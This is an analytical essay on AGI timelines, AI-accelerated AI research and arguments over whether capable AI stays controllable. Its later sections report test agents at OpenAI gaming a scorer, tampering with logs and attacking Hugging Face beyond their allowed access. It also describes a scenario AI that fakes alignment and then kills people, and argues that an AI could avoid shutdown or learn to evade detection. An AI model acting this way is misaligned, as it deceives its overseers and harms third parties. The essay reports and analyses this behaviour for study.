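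Developers partly get around this by having AI systems keep notes, which later sessions read. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's dislike of phone calls, but badly for skills, just as a book is a poor way to learn the violin. Companies can also retrain their models on records of past work. If they can do this cheaply and often, AI could have an advantage over people, because every copy would benefit from what one copy had learned. In September 2026, Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* still listed poor learning from experience among the weaknesses of the most powerful models.

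### How small errors add up

An AI system that gets each step right 99% of the time sounds reliable. But if a task takes 100 steps, one mistake ruins it and the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

LeCun has made a similar argument about the words in a chatbot's answer, each of which has some chance of making the answer wrong. The table gives the chance of success for other cases.

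| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Andrej Karpathy concluded from working on self-driving cars that each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. If so, AI that can do a task most of the time may still be years away from doing it reliably.

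But the same table can support an early date for AGI. Each extra nine of per-step reliability makes the tasks AI can manage ten times as long, so a modest improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look like a sudden leap in what AI can do.

The assumption that one mistake ruins the whole task is also too strict. Programmers make mistakes constantly and fix most of them when the program fails to run. If an AI system gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from about 37% to 90%. The argument therefore applies best to work where errors stay hidden for a long time.

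#### What the time horizons add

METR's time horizons give a rough check on all this. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In February 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success, but only 1 hour 3 minutes for 80% success on the same set of tasks. (METR later lowered the longer figure to about 12 hours.)

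If the model had the same small chance of ruining the task in every minute, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or nearly five hours, but it was about a fourteenth. Compounding errors can't explain a gap that large by themselves. A better explanation is that the model's ability is uneven, so it manages some tasks that take people a day or two and fails at others that take an hour. This is closer to what Marcus describes.

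A model that succeeds on 50% of 14-hour tasks might succeed nearly every time on half of them and almost never on the rest, rather than having a 50% chance on each. Someone who knew which half was which could rely on it for very long jobs.

Reliability has still improved despite the gap. The 80% horizon rose about a hundredfold in three years, from 37 seconds for GPT-4 in 2023. METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, it took roughly eleven months to grow from about an hour to 14 and a half hours, so the 80% horizon in early 2026 matched the 50% horizon of less than a year before.

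Few employers would let a worker who fails one time in five work unsupervised. Extending METR's type of curve to 99% success would shrink the 14-hour horizon at 50% success to about nine seconds. That figure is unreliable, because a few badly written test tasks could produce it, but it shows how little a long 50% horizon guarantees about dependable work. The horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%.

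### Do good scores mean useful work?

Ramez Naam, a futurist who expects AI to progress very fast compared with other technologies, has the best evidence that test scores overstate what AI can do at work. He uses data OpenAI published about its own research. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Naam estimates from the data that, over the first seven months of 2026, the models had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and that they did no better in July than the average for the period.

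On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours. Naam estimates the horizons of newer models using a rule of thumb from the research group Epoch AI. The rule is that a gain of five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the group's combined score from many tests, corresponds to about one doubling of METR's horizon. By this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would have a horizon of around 4 hours and GPT-6 Astra around 11, which are 16 and 44 times the figure from inside OpenAI.

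Naam admits that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. A person may step in because the instructions were vague or because fixing something was quicker than waiting, and OpenAI counts both as work the model didn't finish alone. People also tend to give better assistants harder jobs, which could keep the success rate flat while the assistants improve. But these effects probably don't explain the whole factor of 16.

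A likely reason for the gap is that test designers need tasks that a computer can mark, and real work often has no clear right answer. In November, Naam added data from Google and reported that OpenAI's real-work horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. Sarma and colleagues point to other weaknesses of benchmarks. Models often reach the top of a leading test within two years of its release, and researchers have repeatedly found test questions in training data.

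### What the benchmarks have refuted

Sceptics have often pointed to tests that AI couldn't do. The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known examples, because their designers meant them to be easy for people and new to the machine. AI scores on ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, rose from near zero to high levels in about a year. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. Another test, FrontierMath Tier 4, consists of research-level mathematics problems. The figures below come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, and the technology site QbitAI.

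| Test | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |

GPT-6 Astra got both of the later scores. On the same day, it reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when run with software that manages its memory using features designed by OpenAI, so the surrounding tools matter a great deal. The two FrontierMath scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems between the two. Neither caveat comes close to explaining the rise.

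These results refute the claim that systems built on language models can't plan or cope with anything new. Scoring well on ARC-AGI-3 requires working out the rules of an unfamiliar game and then using them. Mathematical research supports the same conclusion. OpenAI reported in September that AI had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluids, with a proof that could not have been in its training data. Predictions made in 2025 that such work was decades away were wrong.

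LeCun could answer that these systems are no longer plain language models. Their developers train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, let them work at length before answering, and connect them to other software. He may well be right that predicting text was never enough by itself. But then we can't infer much from his argument about when AGI will arrive, since the companies can add whatever was missing and have already done so several times.

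Karpathy's objection holds up better. Working out a game in one sitting is a kind of learning, but a model can do it without being any better at its job next month. The high scores also don't refute Naam. If companies work hard to beat a test and it then stops predicting how well AI does real work, we would expect both high scores and a 15-minute horizon inside OpenAI.

AI can handle many unfamiliar problems, so the strong form of Marcus's argument no longer holds. A weaker form still does, because users can't easily tell in advance which problems AI will fail at.

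### Can AI supply what is missing?

Even if AI has every weakness above in 2026, all of them could be gone by 2028 if AI speeds up AI research enough. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

In a simple model, his conclusion depends on a number, r. Suppose AI's capability doubles, and the improved AI helps researchers find r further doublings with the same number of people and chips as before. Those doublings lead to r × r more, and so on.

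If r is 0.5, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 doublings.

Suppose each doubling of AI capability leads to r further doublings. If r is 0.5, AI eventually becomes four times as capable, and then progress fades. For any r below 1, the total number of doublings, including the first, is 1 ÷ (1 − r). If r is exactly 1, every round adds one more doubling forever. If r is 1.2, ten rounds add up to about 26 doublings, which would make AI some 67 million times as capable. I. J. Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion assumes that r is at least 1, but it could be lower, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

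#### Estimating the strength of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the loop. They track algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Their estimate has three steps:

1. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score.
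2. Each point makes AI research roughly 9% more productive, judging by how much engineers say AI helps them. Together, 4.5 points make it about 50% more productive.
3. Efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so 50% more effort should bring about 50% more efficiency, which is 0.6 of a doubling.

So r is about 0.6. The loop would sustain itself only if each ECI point raised research productivity by 15% instead of 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining in this sense, but they think the loop has been getting stronger.

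The result is fragile. Their paper also lists an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. Using that estimate in the third step, with nothing else changed, raises r to about 1.2, which is enough for runaway growth. But research effort may also be growing much faster than they assume, which would lower r. OpenAI said the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

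Naam is more confident that the loop is weak. He thinks it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas by Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, less than a doubling would be enough. If he means the same quantity, his estimate of r is between 0.1 and 0.2.

#### Bottlenecks and the length of a round

Even a strong feedback loop in AI research could stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computing needs to almost nothing, training still needs about half as much computing power as before. Efficiency has roughly doubled, but it can't rise much further until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. AI research might also speed up without much progress elsewhere, if AI becomes superb at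 optimising code but stays mediocre at managing people.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 paper, adds that the length of each round matters as much as r. It shows that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the rounds rapidly get shorter. If every round takes a year, even an r of 1.2 gives growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. If the rounds take a year, six months, three months and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. Real rounds include months of training on physical chips, and AI may be able to shorten that training but not eliminate it.

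The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a strong feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went very quickly from useless to brilliant by combining persistence with skill. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas doubt the loop will be strong because each unit of AI progress has been getting more expensive, a sign that ideas are becoming harder to find.

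The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing. A computer can check a proof in minutes, so AI can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. But testing an idea for a frontier model can take weeks and many chips, and an idea that helps a small model may not help a big one. Patel is most likely to be right about parts of AI research such as making code run faster, where results are as easy to check as in mathematics.

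### The evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is the best evidence so far on how strong the loop is. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic without taking payment, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

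METR credited most of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. The AI mainly assisted human researchers rather than replacing them. This helps to reconcile the report with Naam's data, because an assistant that can rarely finish a job alone can still make its user much faster.

#### How much faster are the researchers?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Capability depends on computing power as well as ideas, so doubling overall progress means finding ideas perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding ideas takes experiments as well as labour. She calculates that if the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the speedup in ideas, or four to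 nine times. Allowing for the easy ideas running out, she estimates about ten times.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. People are bad at judging how long their work would have taken without help.

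#### What it changes

Progress can double in speed without the loop running away. If hiring and new chips alone would produce one doubling of capability a year, and r is 0.5, each of those doublings eventually leads to one more, so the pace rises to two a year and stays there. An r of 0.6 would multiply the pace by 2.5, and an r between 0.1 and 0.2 would multiply it by at most 1.25.

METR's central estimate therefore fits Cunningham and colleagues' loop reasonably well and Naam's badly. If the report is right, Naam's claim that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak is probably wrong. His broader conclusion, that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, could still be correct. But these calculations assume that the pace has settled. If it is still rising, r is higher than calculated and may already be above 1.

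By default, Cotra expects the speed-up to compound, and a simple extrapolation of it leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward by five months, mainly because of METR's findings, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026).

A pseudonymous blogger offers a less dramatic explanation in a November comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through problems step by step. AI agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no similar speedup until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off boost a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes the acceleration it found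 in three of four measures to reasoning models.

This explanation fits METR's finding that the acceleration was only 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, though it believes AI now accounts for most of it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single step up, but argues that the scores of its unreleased models rule this out. Adding those scores raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, which is weak support for his argument because the change is small and the confidence interval is wide.

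Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify but said that publishing the details would help other companies go faster. His reason is plausible, though withholding the details also serves Anthropic's competitive interests.

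Sceptics can also point to METR's caveats. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. It also reports that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the work and has no confidence in that conclusion.

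A second measurement would be more informative than further argument about the first. If Anthropic got a one-off boost, or if r is around 0.5, its models should still be improving at about twice the old rate in late 2027. If r is above 1, they should be improving much faster than that, unless a bottleneck slows progress.

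## Why do some expect even very capable AI to stay manageable?

Someone can expect AGI within a few years and still not be alarmed, because they expect people to stay in control of it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will adopt AI slowly enough to build safeguards along the way. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks a highly intelligent machine would have no reason to seek power. Gary Marcus doubts that anyone has worked out how AI would kill everybody. Some alignment researchers think their field is doing better than they expected.

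### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed most people's lives but took decades to do it. A normal technology can still do harm. The journalist Derek Thompson pointed out in May 2026 that bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and an early period of "safety chaos" are all normal for a new technology. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word because Narayanan seems to expect something very like AGI within a few decades. This is a fair objection, but more to the name than to the forecast.

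The forecast depends on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. In slides hosted by the World Bank, Narayanan divides the process into four stages and gives an example of each. The last column lists typical obstacles.

| Stage | Narayanan's example | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Expensive experiments |
| Products | An AI code editor | Making the product reliable |
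| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning to use it, cost, safety rules |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Changing organisations, laws and habits |

Adaptation is usually the slowest. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings and gave each machine its own motor. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, quotes the essay's claim that "diffusion is limited by the speed of human, organizational, and institutional change."

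Each stage of developing and adopting AI is also a chance to control it. Suppose a company develops a model that can recommend drug doses. Its engineers can test the model, the firm that turns it into a product can stop it from ordering drugs by itself, a hospital can try it on one ward, and a regulator can withdraw it. A fault would harm many patients only if all of these safeguards failed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of supervision.

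The thesis that AI is a normal technology is about how AI is used, so a single model can't do much to prove or refute it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls it strange that the original essay became more popular after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's excellent test scores don't refute the thesis.

#### What the 2026 figures show

ChatGPT has spread quickly, reaching about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven, less than four years after its launch. Narayanan and Kapoor had already responded to a similar point about rapid adoption in their original essay, noting that 40% of American adults had used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. An insurance company would take years to reorganise around a chatbot, even though a person can try one in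 a minute.

Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The share of American firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds that a firm uses them grow by the same proportion each year. If the odds keep growing at the current rate of about 46% a year, half of firms would use AI by about the end of 2029 and 90% by about the end of 2035. Many of those firms would still be using it only for minor jobs.

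Software shows the same pattern within one industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September. At the highest figure, each unit of coding led to fewer than half as many releases as before, though the typical gap is smaller. People still have to decide what to build, check it and find customers.

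These figures fit the thesis well so far. They are weaker evidence about 2030, because most of the obstacles are human and a sufficiently capable AI might remove some of them. An AI that could learn a company's procedures by reading its files would require much less reorganisation than a code editor does. New companies could also build around AI from the start and take customers from companies that hadn't adapted.

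In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right. More usefully, the version she posted on LessWrong concedes the essay's point about the labour market but disputes its predictions that AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Those predictions are easier to test than a timeline of "decades".

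#### When the danger starts in the lab

Slow diffusion protects people only from dangers that depend on widespread adoption. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing the thesis with the scenario *AI 2027*, points out that the scenario's superintelligence develops in relative isolation inside a lab. It could do harm before hospitals and insurance companies adopt it.

The attack on Hugging Face also began in a lab. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2026 with an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admit that they gave too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how unevenly AI's abilities would grow, and therefore how quickly it would improve at hacking.

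These concessions are substantial, because the original picture included safeguards at every stage, and the world's most advanced companies had neglected them at the earliest stage.

But Narayanan and Kapoor think the incidents support another of their claims, which they call the continuity hypothesis. They expect dangerous behaviour to show up while AI is still too weak to do serious damage, so society will have time to react. The agents were still "incompetent at hiding their traces" when their behaviour became public, and the reaction was fierce.

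People only hear about the agents that get caught, so we would see the same evidence if other agents had hidden their tracks well. This probably isn't a serious problem yet, because a system that makes obvious mistakes in one large incident is unlikely to be flawless in others. It becomes more serious as agents improve, which is when we would most want to rely on the hypothesis. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether the outcry will change how companies behave, and call that a test of their framework.

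### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Pinker has argued since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a wish for power. He says intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and it doesn't supply the end. Humans are both clever and domineering because natural selection, a competitive process, produced our minds. Engineers design AI for other purposes, so he sees no reason to expect an intelligent AI to be domineering. In 2022, readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* discussed his complaint that worried people imagine a tool developing an "alpha-male lust for domination".

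LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in 2019 that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate, any more than horns do. LeCun often points out that orangutans are nearly as clever as chimpanzees but have little interest in dominating each other because they are mostly solitary.

In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and wrote him an open letter instead. According to ITHome's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, Pinker applied the same argument to the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips.

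Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which begins with one of the two endings of *AI 2027*. In that ending, a superintelligence waits until its alignment looks solved, brings about cures for most diseases, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that 2027 was then about six weeks away. *AI 2027* gave that year as the most likely one for the arrival of very advanced AI, not for extinction. In the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030.

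The AI in that ending also shows no desire to dominate people. It kills them because they get in the way of its factories and solar panels.

#### Why almost any goal might be enough

The usual reply to Pinker is that a machine doesn't have to want power for its own sake, because power helps with nearly everything else. Clark's *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* lists four things that would help a capable system with almost any goal: staying switched on, keeping its goal from being changed, getting more resources, and improving its own abilities. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's shorter version is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* notes that people alarmed about AI have long said that no malice is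 necessary, and that the paperclip maximiser was meant to show this.

In 2021, the alignment researcher Alex Turner and his colleagues expressed the idea mathematically. As a simplified example, suppose an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. Its goal is picked at random, so each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest. The AI will then prefer to stay on in nine cases out of ten, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct, because staying on leaves it more options.

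The weak point is the assumption that goals are picked at random. Developers choose goals deliberately and test the results. When LeCun debated Russell in 2019, he objected that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to give it such a foolish objective with no safeguards. Turner has since warned people not to apply his theorem directly to real AI systems, because it describes agents that perfectly maximise a goal, which training doesn't produce.

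Clark has a related objection from moral philosophy. When other participants in a seminar on alignment argued that reasoning from consequences is inevitable, he cited Kant, who thought people should follow principles they could want everyone to follow. On this view, an AI trained to respect rules for their own sake wouldn't treat "don't leave the test environment" as one more obstacle to its goal.

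#### When rules give way

Both sides can be right, depending on how firmly an AI holds to its rules and how much it could gain by breaking them. Suppose an AI values success at a task at 1, and training has led it to assign a penalty of 0.2 to breaking a rule.

| Task | Chance of success within the rules | Chance if it breaks them | Gain from breaking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 99% | 0.04 |
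| Impossible as set | 0% | 60% | 0.60 |

The system follows the rule on the ordinary task, where the gain from breaking it is smaller than the loss, but breaks it on the impossible task, where the gain is three times the loss. Real systems don't necessarily calculate like this, but the example suggests why months of good behaviour on ordinary tasks may be weak evidence of how a system will behave when it can't complete a task honestly. In the July test at OpenAI, some of the agents' tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

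LeCun and Pinker could reply that developers should train AI with a much larger penalty for violations. They should, but training can punish only the violations that somebody detects, so an AI might learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding violations. Researchers can measure how often that happens in practice, but arguments about orangutans or paperclips can't settle the question.

Pinker has conceded more than his tone suggests. According to ITHome, he admits he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and insufficiently constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20%, wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI development. So they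 agree about much of the engineering, but Alexander also wants more time to do it.

#### Is intelligence one thing?

Pinker also doubts that "superintelligence" is a clear idea. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the differences between AI models' scores on tests as varied as grammar and software engineering. He also recalls a spoof paper that "proved" machines can never be larger than humans because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

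Alexander has the better argument here, at least about the general trend. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss, because even a very intelligent system would have to wait for cells to grow and factories to be built. This limits how fast it could act, though not what it could eventually do.

### Marcus on extinction by 2030

Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Marcus (2026) published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, which told the CNN presenter and everyone else not to worry about that particular scenario. Marcus defended Coxon against people who had lied about his career, and accepted that Coxon was in a position to say what his colleagues believed. But he argued that knowing what AI researchers believe about extinction doesn't tell us whether they are right, and that they have no special expertise in how the world outside their field works.

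Marcus's main objection is that nobody has convincingly explained how AI would kill every single person, even if it were superintelligent, wanted to take over, and could not be unplugged. He thinks neither of the first two conditions is true yet. Marcus says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation, and he considers the attempt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best so far, but unconvincing. He thinks people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work.

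Killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's population would leave around 800,000 survivors, probably scattered over islands, deserts and research stations. *AI 2027* accounts for this by having drones hunt the survivors down. But that requires an AI with enough factories, power stations and robots of its own to keep going without people. It is difficult to see how anyone, however clever, could build all that by 2030 starting from the robots of 2026.

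Researchers at RAND examined three ways AI might cause extinction: nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that they couldn't rule extinction out, but found that all three would need human action and that anyone attempting them would face major constraints. One of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each relies on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. That is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, whether 10% or 0.1%. The need for human action is less reassuring than it sounds, since an AI could pay people to help or deceive them about what they were helping with.

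Yudkowsky usually answers Marcus's objection by comparing the situation to chess. He argues that you can be sure the best chess program will beat you without knowing which moves it will use, so it's unreasonable to demand the exact moves. But the comparison works only if the AI starts from a reasonable position. A decent player with an extra queen and two extra rooks can beat a grandmaster, and humanity would start with all of the armies, most of the factories and the off switches. How long that advantage lasts depends on how much of it people hand over to AI.

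Marcus's argument is therefore strongest against the date in his title. He accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, and by then AI may run a good part of the world's industry. The argument also doesn't address the concern of people who find even a small chance of extinction by 2030 intolerable.

#### Worried about other things

Marcus does worry about AI. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that three weeks later he warned on television that AI would cost lives, and said that letting the companies police themselves left infrastructure vulnerable. He voiced similar worries in a 2023 interview, Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, where he described how people might use AI to manipulate markets, Americans might blame Russia, and the quarrel might escalate into nuclear war.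 Asked in effect whether that would mean extinction, he said he didn't know.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, goes further than Marcus. He has suggested that something like AGI may already exist, yet in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* he says that extinction by AI is about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow and deciding to wipe us out. He blames science fiction for the fear. Films may well have made people readier to believe in killer machines, but that doesn't show whether such machines are possible. The comparison with aliens also leaves out that people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build advanced AI.

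### Researchers who think alignment is going well

Some people who work on alignment think it is a solvable engineering problem. Quintin Pope took the strongest position, saying in a 2023 debate, published as Shapira's *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, that alignment had "been basically solved". Much of the discussion was about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers like those that scored well. This training had turned models that only continued a text into assistants that usually do what people ask and refuse most dangerous requests.

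The same year, Pope and Nora Belrose argued more broadly that an AI should be easier to shape than a child. In their view, parents and employers can only reward and punish what they see a person do, while AI developers can read every number inside a model, copy the model, run it through a million situations and adjust it directly.

Turner, whose theorem helped make the case for worry, also helped to develop steering vectors, which provide some of the evidence for optimism. Researchers record a model's internal activity while it processes two contrasting texts, such as one about love and one about hate, and subtract the second record from the first. Adding the difference back in while the model is writing shifts its output towards love, with no retraining. Anthropic used a related technique to produce a version of Claude that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge. Results like these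 show that researchers can sometimes find and change what drives a model's behaviour, although changing what a model writes about falls far short of guaranteeing its goals.

Even so, Turner puts his P(doom) at 25%, according to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. He thinks technical alignment is going better than expected, but an AI that reliably does what its owners want can still be dangerous if they misuse it. He left Google DeepMind because, in his view, its contract with the Pentagon lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

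Jan Leike is a more surprising optimist because he left OpenAI in 2024 complaining about its safety culture. By January 2026 he was leading alignment research at Anthropic and wrote that alignment wasn't solved but increasingly looked solvable. He pointed to automated audits, in which one AI system tests another in many situations that might lead it to misbehave. These audits had found less misbehaviour in newer models. He wrote this before the summer's incidents, and in September his colleague Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence.

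The two Anthropic researchers don't necessarily contradict each other, because Leike's evidence comes from present models and Hubinger was talking about much more capable ones. Liron Shapira, who hosted both debates and expects disaster, raised this problem with Pope. An observer a million years ago, he said, would have seen fish that were good at swimming and beavers that were good at building dams, and would have had no reason to expect a species to fly to the moon. Perhaps evidence about today's models is equally uninformative about their successors.

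The comparison proves less than Shapira wants, since AI developers don't have to wait a million years between observations. They can check whether each new model is as well behaved as the last. But the checks in 2026 gave mixed results. The week Singal wrote his article, OpenAI announced that it was withholding its latest model because of safety concerns. An optimist can say that the tests worked, but we'd also expect to see such a decision if alignment were getting harder.

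### Security failure or loss of control?

Both sides cite the incidents of 2026 as evidence. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, cybersecurity practitioners mostly think the companies neglected basic precautions, while AI safety researchers see a crisis in alignment.

The best evidence about Hugging Face comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI. They report spending only six days in total at OpenAI, but apart from the redactions the report notes, OpenAI withheld nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

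OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked on every exercise. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

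This supports Pinker on one point. The agents were trying to get a good score, and the investigators' explanation of their motive includes no wish to rule anyone. It also supports his critics, because the ordinary goal of passing a test was enough to lead the agents to coordinate an attack on another company. They gained access to the internet and to each other because both were useful, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. However, the investigators had to infer the motive from what the agents did and wrote, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its behaviour.

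#### Whose fault was it?

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, says that the agents weren't "cheating" or "hacking" but were "not properly restricted" and followed a logical path to an outside server. He is right about the restrictions but wrong about the cheating, which the investigators documented in detail. Following a logical path to the server also doesn't rule out hacking.

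The L.A. Times column says the agents were still under their handlers' control, though the handlers had stopped paying attention. These claims are hard to reconcile, because OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any moment, but only if it knew there was a reason to.

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that official investigators may help OpenAI defend itself if they ask why the agents misbehaved instead of what managers decided and how they designed the test. But the company can be responsible even if the agents misbehaved, and it is still worth knowing that the agents are prone to misbehave.

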